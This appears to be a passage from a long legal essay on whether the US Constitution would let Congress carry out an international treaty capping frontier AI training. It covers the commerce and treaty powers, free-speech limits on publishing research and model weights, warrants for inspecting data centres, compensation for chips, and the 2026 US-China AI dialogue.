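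| Limits on a private person's non-commercial training at home | Probably, as long as *Raich* stands | A second legal basis, which could decide the case |
| Ban on unpaid research | Doubtful if the work involves no trade and stays local | A legal basis that Congress might otherwise lack |
| Displacement of state AI laws | Yes | Very little |

The main threat to a rule on large training runs would be a return to the narrow reading of "commerce" that Justice Thomas defended in his dissent in *Gonzales v. Raich*. He argued that the founders used the word for buying, selling and transporting goods, as opposed to productive activities like manufacturing and farming. On that view, training a model is production, so Congress could stop a company from selling the model to customers in other states but not from making it.

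A treaty would then matter for the agreement's central rule. But in *Bond*, Thomas also rejected Holmes's rule, so a Court that adopted his views on both powers would leave Congress without either basis for the ban. That seems unlikely, because reading the commerce power so narrowly would endanger a large part of federal law, including much of the regulation of factories and farms.

Even Thomas's reading would leave Congress a good deal of control over AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors of the kind AI chips need. Importing those chips is foreign commerce, and moving them from a port to a data centre in another state is interstate commerce. Congress could require a licence to buy or ship them and make buyers report where they keep them. The United States already restricts exports of AI chips without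 a treaty.

Congress could not make other countries do the same. If Taiwan, the Netherlands or Japan kept supplying a country that had refused to join the treaty, American controls would move the training elsewhere. The treaty would be valuable here for binding foreign governments rather than for giving Congress more power.

Federal inspectors already work inside private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present. Congress could impose the same condition on data centres that serve customers. Admitting Chinese inspectors would be much harder politically, but Congress's power over the data centre would not depend on the inspectors' nationality.

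The draft would hardly affect the hobbyist training a model at home in Oregon, because her 10^20 operations were a hundredth of the amount at which monitoring begins.

Someone with better equipment could cross the line. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, so a single H100, which costs roughly $31,000, would take about four months. By the same arithmetic, all 16 would take two years to reach the main limit but could exceed the limit on retraining an existing model in about ten weeks. A wealthy enthusiast could therefore break the ban with equipment that the draft allows her to keep at home without monitoring.

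She would argue that she sells nothing and that her model is not a commodity like wheat or marijuana. Her lawyers might add that an AI agreement is meant to prevent a catastrophe, not to regulate supply and demand. They might also compare the agreement to the distilling ban that the Texas judge refused to uphold under the commerce power.

The government could fairly reply that Raich's caregivers also charged nothing, and that a free model can compete with a paid one. A model is also easier to pass on than marijuana, because anyone can copy the file. Inspectors who found a copy might not be able to tell whether a hobbyist or a company had made it. If Congress wrote these findings into a comprehensive statute, the rule would probably survive under *Raich*.

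Congress could strengthen its case by applying the limit only to training on chips that have crossed a state or national border. After *Lopez*, Congress re-enacted the school gun ban for guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce, and lower courts have upheld the new version. Nearly every AI chip in the United States would meet a similar condition. Congress could regulate people who rent computing power over the internet even more easily, because renting is a commercial transaction.

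A rule on unpaid research is the hardest to defend under the commerce power, because research does not always need chips. A retired mathematician could use pencil and paper to work out a much more efficient way to train models, then explain it to a few friends in her town. Nobody would have paid her, and she would have bought no specialized equipment.

The government could argue that her idea might help someone build a dangerous model, which might then damage the national economy. The Court rejected a similar argument in *Lopez*, that guns in schools would eventually harm national productivity. But the government could make a better argument from *Raich*. If one good idea lets people train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the computing power, exempting amateur researchers could defeat the limit on commercial training runs. Scalia gave a very similar reason for voting to uphold the marijuana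 ban.

A court might accept that the research ban was necessary and still doubt that it was proper. A general power to decide which mathematical problems people may work on looks much more like a great and independent power than a rule about six plants does. The argument for the ban would be easier if the researcher posted her results online, because Congress can regulate the channels of interstate commerce, and easier still if a company employed her.

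In practice, Congress could restrict most AI research without deciding what to do about her. Companies fund much of the frontier research, and Congress could attach conditions to federal grants for universities. The drafters suggest that governments begin with funding and publication. Rules on publication would raise free speech problems that a treaty could not remove. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines these problems for the classification of AI research.

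### State AI laws and the federal bills of 2026

States have already begun to regulate frontier AI. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a 2026 paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. ARI complains that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks.

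Most of this could continue under an agreement like the institute's draft. A company can publish a safety plan and obey a limit on training. A state's disclosure rules could conflict with the agreement if they forced a company to publish research that the agreement required it to keep secret, and the federal statute would then prevail.

Congress could also displace state AI laws more widely without a treaty. Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* quotes a commentator who says the constitutional basis for doing so lies "primarily" in the commerce power. Companies have a serious practical argument for displacing these laws. An article on Notice & Comment points out that a pork producer can build different pens for pigs it sells in California, but an AI company cannot afford fifty training runs to suit fifty states. Whatever the company changes for one state will affect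 the model it offers everywhere.

People disagree about what Congress should put in place of the state laws. The International Center for Law & Economics wants Congress to override state and local rules on how companies design and train models, as it overrode state rules on airlines when it deregulated them. ARI would allow this only after Congress enacted strong federal safety rules, and only for the specific functions those rules covered. By the summer of 2026, each of the three leading developers had published its own plan for federal legislation, and the Senate Commerce Committee was preparing to consider frontier AI bills.

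The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. But the President cannot override state laws this way. A Harvard Law Review essay criticizing an executive order against state AI laws explains that state law ordinarily gives way only when Congress overrides it or a court finds that it conflicts with valid federal law.

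The obstacle to federal rules on frontier AI is therefore political. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and hardly any of the freeze's opponents needed to claim that Congress lacked the power to impose it. A President who could not get ordinary majorities in both houses to override California's law would have little chance of persuading two thirds of the Senate to do it by treaty.

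### Where *Missouri v. Holland* could decide the case

Under current law, Congress might need Holmes's rule for only a few of the draft's requirements. The best example is a ban on unpaid research that somebody does without specialized equipment and shares only locally. Another is the draft's suggestion that American and Chinese officials interview people who used to do restricted research, and that governments monitor where they now work.

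A law that required a retired researcher to attend interviews would have to overcome the 2012 health insurance decision, since she is no longer engaged in the commerce Congress wants to regulate. The government could reply that the interviews help it enforce limits on an industry she once worked in. That might be enough, but a treaty requiring the interviews would give the government a more direct argument.

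Non-commercial training at home would join this group if the Court narrowed *Raich*. Barnett's fallback position would probably protect a person who trained a model on her own chips and kept it for herself. It would help her less if she put the model online for the public to download, because she would no longer be producing it only for her own use.

The treaty's wording would also matter in each of these cases, especially to a court that took Michael Ramsey's view and let Congress go only as far as the treaty required. The institute's draft requires countries to prevent banned research by anyone within their borders, but not to do anything about the Oregon hobbyist's small model.

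That could change without another Senate vote. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the research ban, the coalition's technical body would have to lower the monitoring threshold a hundredfold in a little over four years to catch equally capable models. Her run of 10^20 operations would then be at the threshold. A court willing to follow Holmes might still hesitate to let Congress regulate her gaming computer under a threshold that senators had never approved.

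Micky Rife's case depended on the treaty in much this way, but the appeals court that decided it had to follow *Missouri v. Holland*. The Supreme Court is not bound by that precedent, so a treaty argument there would need five justices who read the commerce power narrowly but the treaty power broadly. Scalia read the commerce power broadly in *Raich* and the treaty power narrowly in *Bond*, and Thomas read both powers narrowly.

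## What no treaty can authorize

A treaty might give Congress power over a retired mathematician's unpaid research, but it could not take away her freedom of speech. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in 1957, in a case about two women who killed their husbands at American military bases.

### Civilians before military courts

Clarice Covert killed her husband, an Air Force sergeant, in England, and Dorothy Smith killed hers, an Army officer, in Japan. Both women were civilians, but a federal statute let military courts try people "accompanying the armed forces" abroad, without the jury the Constitution guarantees in criminal trials. Britain had agreed in 1942 that American military courts could try servicemen's families, and the United States had a similar arrangement with Japan. The government defended the statute as a necessary and proper way to carry out these agreements, much as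 it had defended the bird statute in 1920.

The Supreme Court upheld the military trials in June 1956, then agreed to hear the cases again. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), it ruled for the women by six votes to two. Two members of the earlier majority had left the Court and a third, Justice Harlan, had changed sides, according to a teaching text from Oxford University Press.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for four of the six. He said no agreement with another country can give Congress or any other branch a power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". Otherwise the President and the Senate could amend the Constitution without following Article V. He also pointed out that a later statute can override a treaty. Since the statute must obey the Constitution, it would make no sense to exempt the treaty.

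Holmes had thought the wording of the Supremacy Clause might set a looser standard for treaties than for statutes. Black, like Missouri's lawyers in 1920, thought the wording only kept older treaties in force. But he left *Missouri v. Holland* standing because the bird treaty had not conflicted with any specific provision of the Constitution. The Tenth Amendment was no obstacle either, since it reserves only undelegated powers, and the states and the people had delegated the power to make valid treaties.

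A treaty can therefore add to the subjects on which Congress may legislate, but it cannot lift a prohibition.

Only four justices signed Black's opinion. The other two in the majority, Felix Frankfurter and Harlan, decided only that military courts could not try civilian family members for capital crimes in peacetime. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a majority adopted Black's rule. A Washington, D.C., law banned signs criticizing a foreign government near its embassy, and the law's defenders cited the country's treaty duty to protect the dignity of embassies. The Court quoted Black and struck down the ban. Lawyers now rarely dispute the rule, but they disagree about what each prohibition would mean for AI.

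### Research papers, source code and model weights

A cap on training compute would probably not violate the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. A company could argue that limiting its chips limits the text its model can produce, and cite a 1983 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. But that tax applied only to the press, while a cap would apply equally to a chatbot and to a model that designs proteins.

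Rules on publishing code are harder to defend. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a federal rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that he won because he was using the program to communicate with other researchers. The appeals court protected his source code, which people write and read, but did not extend its ruling to object code, the version that runs on a machine. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding. In 2000 a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

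Mark and Scher think that training algorithms resemble source code, because engineers teach, discuss and improve them. They compare a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, to object code. People don't use weights to explain ideas to each other, so Mark and Scher expect courts to leave weights unprotected.

That is plausible but unsettled. A model uses its weights to produce text that people want to read, and the Supreme Court has protected the right to receive speech, even foreign propaganda. Mark and Scher themselves expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, but the law professor Peter Salib, whom they cite, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech.

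The government might not need to win this argument. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was partly expression but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. A ban on posting the weights of a dangerous model would have a similar justification, though a ban covering all weights, including those of harmless models, would be harder to defend.

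The ban on publishing certain research in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement is much harder to defend, because a research paper is plainly speech and the ban depends on the paper's topic. Mark and Scher call a system for classifying AI research a "classic prior restraint", one that stops speech before anyone can hear it. Courts nearly always reject such restraints. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

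The government's best precedent is weak. In 1979 a federal trial judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Under the Atomic Energy Act, such information is secret as soon as somebody creates it, even outside the government. Then a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule. Mark and Scher note that the government had direct evidence of what a nuclear bomb can do. A paper on cheaper AI training is further removed from any disaster, because somebody would have to use it to build a model and that model would then have to cause the harm.

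Congress could instead punish researchers after they publish. Lawyers do not usually call that a prior restraint, but a court would still apply strict scrutiny to a criminal law against publishing on one scientific topic. The government would have to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A treaty would be useful evidence that many governments took the danger seriously, though *Boos* left open whether an international obligation can itself be a compelling interest.

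A general ban on publishing research into better training methods would probably fail even with a treaty behind it, because it would cover papers on merely making small models cheaper to train. A ban would have a better chance if it covered only detailed instructions for methods the government could show to be dangerous. So the retired mathematician from the earlier example could probably still explain her idea to her friends.

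Congress has more room to restrict experiments than to restrict papers. If it stops a laboratory from running a large test on its chips, anyone can still describe how the test would work. The government can also ask people who choose to work for it to keep secrets. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review before publication.

### A licence before release

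Under a licensing system, a developer could release its model once the model passed the government's tests. Mark and Scher classify this as an administrative prior restraint, which courts accept more readily. If the First Amendment applies, the law must set clear standards, require a prompt decision and let the developer go to court, where the government must justify a refusal. Some of these safeguards come from a 1965 decision about film censorship in Maryland. A court might not require those if the system regulated only the time, place and manner of release, regardless of the content of speech.

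Safety tests make that exemption hard to claim. An examiner who checks whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon has to look at the content of its answers, so a court could apply strict scrutiny. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. A licensing law would be easiest to defend if it named a few severe risks, as the developers' own safety policies do, rather than letting an official block any model he considered bad for society.

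The First Amendment therefore limits how a licensing rule can be written but does not prohibit one. If an international agreement gave American and Chinese inspectors a veto over releases, as the institute's draft does for some training runs, an American judge would need the power to overrule a Chinese inspector who blocked a release without a good reason.

### Inspectors in private data centres

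The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. The Senate faced this limit when it considered the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants. Some inspections are routine visits to plants that a country has declared. Others are challenge inspections, which one country requests at a site in another because it suspects a violation.

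The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions, according to a statement by President Clinton reproduced by Disarmament Diplomacy. The last condition required warrants for inspections without the owner's consent, as Clinton (1997) certified the next day in *Message to the Congress on the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* credits Senators Trent Lott and Jesse Helms with the compromise and notes that the convention's own inspection provisions did not include it.

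The 1998 statute that carried out the convention, which appears in GovInfo's *Title 22*, sets out a procedure for meeting this condition. Federal officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the officials apply for an administrative warrant, which requires no evidence of a crime. They must show, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the international body chose it under the convention's procedures. If they do, the judge must promptly issue the warrant. For a challenge inspection without consent, they need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that somebody has broken the law.

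Congress could use much the same procedure for routine visits to declared data centres, but it would have to change two details. The chemical statute generally keeps inspectors away from research data unless the convention requires access, but AI inspectors might need such data to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Each chemical warrant also sets start and end dates for a visit, whereas the institute's draft calls for resident inspectors and permanent cameras. Congress would need a warrant designed for continuous monitoring, or a licensing system in which operators agree to monitoring in advance.

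Lawyers disagree about whether licensing could replace warrants altogether. Courts allow some inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries, but in 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels. Even in these industries, the rules must limit inspectors' discretion. In congressional testimony published by the Cato Institute, a witness doubted that the convention's warrantless inspections would fit the exception. AI data centres have a much shorter history of regulation than mines, so relying on the exception would be risky. It would also save little time, because a judge must issue a routine warrant promptly when the paperwork is in order.

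Challenge inspections, which the institute's draft would also allow, are the real difficulty. Suppose China suspects a warehouse in Nevada because of a tip from a spy it does not want to expose. China's suspicion alone would not give American officials probable cause, so a judge would have to refuse the warrant. The same would be true of a private home where somebody was thought to be hiding chips.

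The United States would then have broken its promise unless the agreement made an exception. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one, which lets a country take account of its constitutional obligations on searches and property when it gives inspectors access. An AI agreement needs a similar clause and a duty to offer other evidence, such as electricity records the government can lawfully obtain, when a judge refuses entry.

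The 1998 statute also lets the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the Constitution does not require. If the United States insisted on the same exception in an AI agreement, China would probably want it too, and either government could then keep inspectors out of the sites the other most wanted to see.

### Paying for chips

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". The amendment would therefore make an AI agreement more expensive, but it would not prevent the government from collecting chips.

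How much the government would owe depends on what it did with a company's chips. If officials took possession of them, the government would almost certainly have to pay. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a federal order requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking. An Nvidia H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so Congress would have to appropriate about $3.1 billion to pay for the chips in a data centre that had 100,000 of them.

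A rule that left the chips with their owner but restricted their use would cost the government much less. A 1979 Supreme Court case under the Migratory Bird Treaty Act is a helpful precedent. Federal rules banned traders from selling Native American artefacts made with the feathers of protected birds, even pieces they had obtained lawfully before the birds were protected. The Court held that the government owed the traders nothing, partly because they could still keep the artefacts, give them away or charge people to see them. A company that could no longer train large models but could still run existing ones would be in a similar position.

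Permanently disabling the chips is the disputed case. The government could cite an 1887 decision that Kansas owed nothing to a brewer whose brewery lost most of its value when the state banned alcohol. The company could answer that its chips were still useful for weather forecasts and medical research, so disabling them did more than stop the dangerous use. The company has the better argument if monitoring would have been enough. Negotiators could avoid much of this dispute by letting owners sell their chips to a monitored data centre.

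The government could also have to pay compensation for inspections, because the Supreme Court treats trade secrets as property. The chemical weapons statute lets a company sue the United States if an international inspector takes its property without compensation. If the company presents initial evidence that an inspector leaked its secrets, the government has to disprove the claim. An AI company would want at least as much protection, since a stolen copy of its best model could be worth more than its chips.

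### Orders to state officials

Commandeering is a federal order that state legislatures or officials carry out a federal programme. The Supreme Court has ruled against it three times. In *New York v. United States* (1992), it held that Congress could not make states choose between regulating radioactive waste as Congress wished and taking ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down a requirement that local law enforcement officers run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it held that Congress also cannot forbid a state legislature to legalize something, in that case sports betting.

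Under these decisions, Congress could not order California to enact a cap on training runs, tell its sheriffs to search garages for chips, or stop the state from repealing its own AI safety law. But Congress could itself prohibit the training runs and send federal agents to enforce the ban, even if state law allowed the runs. It could also offer states money for their help, within limits. A general cap could cover a state university's supercomputer, because the Court allows Congress to apply the same rule to states and private parties that engage in the same activity.

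It is less clear whether a treaty changes any of this. The Center for the Study of Federalism notes that the Constitution's text does not settle how far the Tenth Amendment affects the treaty power. A defender of federal power could argue that the ban on commandeering does not limit a valid treaty, because the ban comes from that amendment and neither Holmes nor Black treated the amendment as a barrier to one. A treaty already requires local police to tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether that requirement is commandeering.

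The argument against an exception is stronger. Nobody doubted in 1992 that Congress could regulate radioactive waste, yet it still could not give orders to New York. A treaty that only gave Congress power over AI research should not let it give orders to states either. State judges are different because the Supremacy Clause expressly binds them to apply treaties and federal law.

The rule would do little to weaken an agreement on frontier AI, because large data centres are few enough for federal inspectors to cover. Searching thousands of homes and small offices for hidden chips would be much harder without local police, and the federal government would have to persuade states to help.

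### A threshold that can change after the Senate votes

An American company would want to know whether a vote by the international technical body that the institute's draft proposes could criminalize its lawful training run.

The closest precedent concerns the pesticide methyl bromide. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer banned its production in developed countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would agree on at later meetings. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for such uses. Up to 7,659 tons could be newly produced, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule authorizing the full amounts.

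The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the parties had also agreed to conditions, such as taking account of available stocks, and that the EPA had ignored them. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the group in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), holding that the parties' later decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. The judges compared the decisions to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour agreed later by the members of a treaty on saving fuel, which nobody would think had changed American traffic law.

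The court warned that treating the decisions as law would raise serious constitutional problems. Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the President's signature and the Senate's consent. The court read the statute and the treaty as creating a political commitment, which let it avoid deciding whether such an arrangement was unconstitutional.

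Lawyers disagreed at once about how much the court had decided. Opinio Juris' *DC Circuit Rejects Delegation to International Environmental Institutions* (2006), a blog post published two days after the ruling, emphasized the warning about delegation. The following week, Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. Judge Harry Edwards had already stressed in a separate opinion that the ruling was narrow. He relied mainly on the protocol being only an "agreement to agree", with no details about the exemption for the later decisions to interpret.

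An AI treaty could explicitly set a limit of 10^24 operations and specify how the technical body may lower it. The Montreal Protocol has such a procedure for "adjustments", which take effect without a new Senate vote, and the Clean Air Act's definition of the protocol includes them. The 2005 deadline for methyl bromide began as an adjustment in 1997. Congress still passed a statute telling the EPA to follow the schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998", and so did not commit itself to later changes.

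Congress could go further and make every future threshold binding as soon as the technical body adopted it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that is constitutional. The institute's draft lets the United States object to a change, which would help the government's case, but the President's representative would presumably decide whether to object without Congress. A criminal penalty that depended on a foreign vote and an American diplomat's failure to object would be hard to defend before the Court.

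Having an American agency adopt each new threshold would be safer. Congress may delegate decisions to an agency if it supplies an "intelligible principle", a lenient test that the Supreme Court applied again in 2025 when it upheld a telephone subsidy programme. The statute could tell the agency to lower the threshold whenever the technical body did so and the agency agreed that smaller runs had become dangerous. Mark and Scher add that Congress would have to grant this authority clearly, because courts are suspicious when agencies claim major new powers under old statutes.

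This arrangement would add delay. The EPA took about nine months to turn the March 2004 decision on methyl bromide into a final rule. If the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability fell by two-thirds each year, it would fall by more than half in nine months. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI. Congress could let the agency issue a temporary limit at once and hear objections afterwards.

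The Constitution's ban on ex post facto laws would protect a company that finished training a model before the agency lowered the limit, however quickly the agency acted. If the company used 5 × 10^23 operations in March and the limit fell to 10^23 in April, prosecutors could not punish it for the training. The government would have to rely on rules about what the company did with the model afterward.

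## Which kind of AI agreement would bind, and for how long

The United States has not yet joined a binding agreement that limits frontier AI. It has signed but not ratified one convention on AI, and it has a loose arrangement to hold talks with China.

### What governments have agreed so far

The convention comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. The convention deals with AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. American officials helped negotiate it, and the Biden administration signed it on September 5, 2024, the day it opened for signature. Until the United States ratifies the convention, its only duty is to avoid defeating the convention's purpose.

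Ratifying the convention would do little to restrict a company's giant training run. The convention mainly covers how governments use AI, and it lets each country choose how to address the risks from private companies. It exempts national defence and most research and development on unreleased systems, which would normally include training. It contains no outright prohibition, but it requires countries to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

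The convention also has a federal clause, which would let the United States join without relying on *Missouri v. Holland*. A federal country may limit its obligations to fit the way its constitution divides power, as long as the convention applies to its central government. On matters that belong to the states, Washington would only have to inform the states of the convention's rules, recommend those rules and encourage the states to act. The clause lets a country reduce its obligations to other governments, whereas the federalism understanding that the Senate attached to the human rights covenant in 1992 left them intact.

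The talks with China are more relevant to frontier AI but much less formal. China announced a dialogue on AI after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. The United States had made no similar announcement when CSIS, a Washington research institute, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The first exchange took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

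After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, each government announced the results separately. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two announcements side by side. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised another exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and said the exchange would be "in November 2026". The two countries also agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it.

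The White House does not want the dialogue to grow into regulation. Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (reported in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and the public did not know who would staff the incident channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met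 in Shenzhen for about an hour on November 19. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, though officials may have met without announcing it.

After the two presidents discussed AI, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use it (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of November 28, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said he and Xi had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

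Some members of Congress want far more. In September Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a "comprehensive" AI treaty with China, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026). The article's summary compares the task to the nuclear arms agreement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in the 1980s. Nine days later seventeen Democratic senators, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, wrote to Trump asking for a formal agreement on developing, testing and using advanced models. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they wanted a way to verify compliance and asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development.

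If every senator attended, seventeen would be half of the 34 needed to block a treaty and fifty short of the 67 needed to approve one.

### Two votes of 61 to 38

The Senate voted 61 to 38 for the disability convention in 2012, but the convention failed because it was a treaty and needed a two-thirds majority. The law approving the North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate by the same vote in November 1993, because President Clinton had put the agreement to both houses as a congressional-executive agreement, which needs only a simple majority in each.

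An AI agreement would be harder to pass than the trade agreement was. Under a procedure called fast track, Congress had promised to vote on trade agreements without amendments or long delays. It has made no such promise for AI, so opponents could hold up the bill until 60 senators voted to end debate. That is still seven fewer than a treaty needs when every senator is present, though the House would also have to pass the bill.

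Republicans suffered losses in the midterm elections (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This may make ordinary majorities easier to find, since the seventeen senators are all Democrats. But Congress cannot negotiate an agreement by itself, and the President has shown little interest in a strict one. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*).

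Opponents would probably object that an AI agreement this important has to be a treaty. The constitutional scholars Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued in 1995 that practice since the Second World War had made agreements approved by majorities in both houses of Congress interchangeable with treaties. Laurence Tribe replied that the Senate's two-thirds vote would mean little if a President could avoid it whenever the votes were missing. The Constitution's text supports Tribe, but decades of trade agreements support Ackerman and Golove. A court might well decline to decide the question. When opponents of the North American trade agreement sued on this ground, the Eleventh Circuit ruled in 2001 that the matter was for the political branches.

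Arms control is a better comparison than trade for a cap on training runs. Under a 1961 statute, the United States could agree to limit its weapons either by treaty or with an act of Congress. Richard Nixon used both methods in 1972 for two agreements he signed with the Soviet Union on the same day. He sent the one limiting missile defences to the Senate as a treaty. The other froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and both houses approved it by joint resolution. The Senate has since said repeatedly that it expects major arms agreements to be submitted as treaties, so some senators who liked an AI agreement might still oppose it if it were not.

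Only a treaty clearly gives Congress the extra power that Holmes recognized in *Missouri v. Holland*, because his argument started from Article II. When both houses approve a congressional-executive agreement, they normally rely on powers Congress already has, and it would be strange if Congress could enlarge those powers by voting for an agreement. One could argue that the Necessary and Proper Clause covers every federal power, including whatever power the President has to make agreements without the Senate. But this would let ordinary majorities use Holmes's rule without the two-thirds vote that best justifies it. Several judges have asked the Supreme Court to reconsider the rule even for treaties, so the Court is unlikely to extend it.

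Using a congressional-executive agreement instead of a treaty would give up little federal power over frontier AI, because the commerce power already supports most of the likely rules. The agreement would be legally risky mainly for a ban on unpaid research and, if the Court narrowed *Raich*, for limits on training models at home.

Negotiators could therefore divide the agreement as Nixon did. They could put the cap and the rules on chips into a congressional-executive agreement, and the limits on unpaid research into a separate treaty. If the Senate rejected the treaty, the cap would survive. But China might refuse to accept one part without the other.

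### A duty to Mexico that Texas could ignore

The Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* shows that serious problems can arise when the United States joins a treaty but Congress never passes a law to carry it out.

In 1993 police in Houston arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for taking part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls. He confessed. Nobody told him that he could contact Mexico's consulate, although a treaty on consular relations required that he be told. A Texas jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to death. Mexico sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between countries. In 2004 that court ruled that Medellín and fifty other Mexicans were entitled to a new review of their cases, to see whether not being told had harmed them.

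President George W. Bush disagreed with the ruling but decided to obey it, and in 2005 he told state courts to carry out the reviews. The Texas courts refused. Medellín took his case to the Supreme Court, and Texas won by six votes to three.

All the justices accepted that the United States owed Mexico the reviews under international law. But the treaties behind the ruling were not self-executing, so only Congress, not the President acting alone, could make the ruling binding on the Texas courts. Justice John Paul Stevens, who voted for Texas, urged the state to grant Medellín the review anyway, since it would burden Texas little and the honour of the whole country was at stake. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, while a bill to carry out the ruling was still pending in Congress.

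An AI treaty could produce the same result. Suppose it set up a tribunal, and the tribunal ruled that the California company's training run broke the treaty. The President might agree and order the company to stop. If Congress had passed no law to implement the treaty, the company could ignore both the tribunal and the President, unless an older statute covered the run. The United States would then have to explain to China why it could not stop a breach it had admitted.

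The Senate has dealt with this risk before. In 1986 it consented to the Genocide Convention on the condition that the President wait for Congress to pass implementing legislation before ratifying. Congress passed it in 1988, and the United States then joined. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention before it had a statute, and was bound for about eighteen months without one. The Genocide Convention is the better model for a cap on training runs. A two-year delay would be a serious drawback, but other governments could wait for the American statute before accepting limits.

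### What a President can do alone

The Supreme Court has more readily enforced some agreements that a President made without any vote. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognized the Soviet government, which assigned the American government its claims to property in the United States. The property included money that a Russian company had deposited with August Belmont, a private banker in New York, before the Soviets nationalized the company. New York's courts would not normally help a foreign government take property without paying for it. In *Belmont* (1937) and *Pink* (1942), the Supreme Court held that state policy could not override the agreement, because the President could settle such claims as part of recognizing a foreign government.

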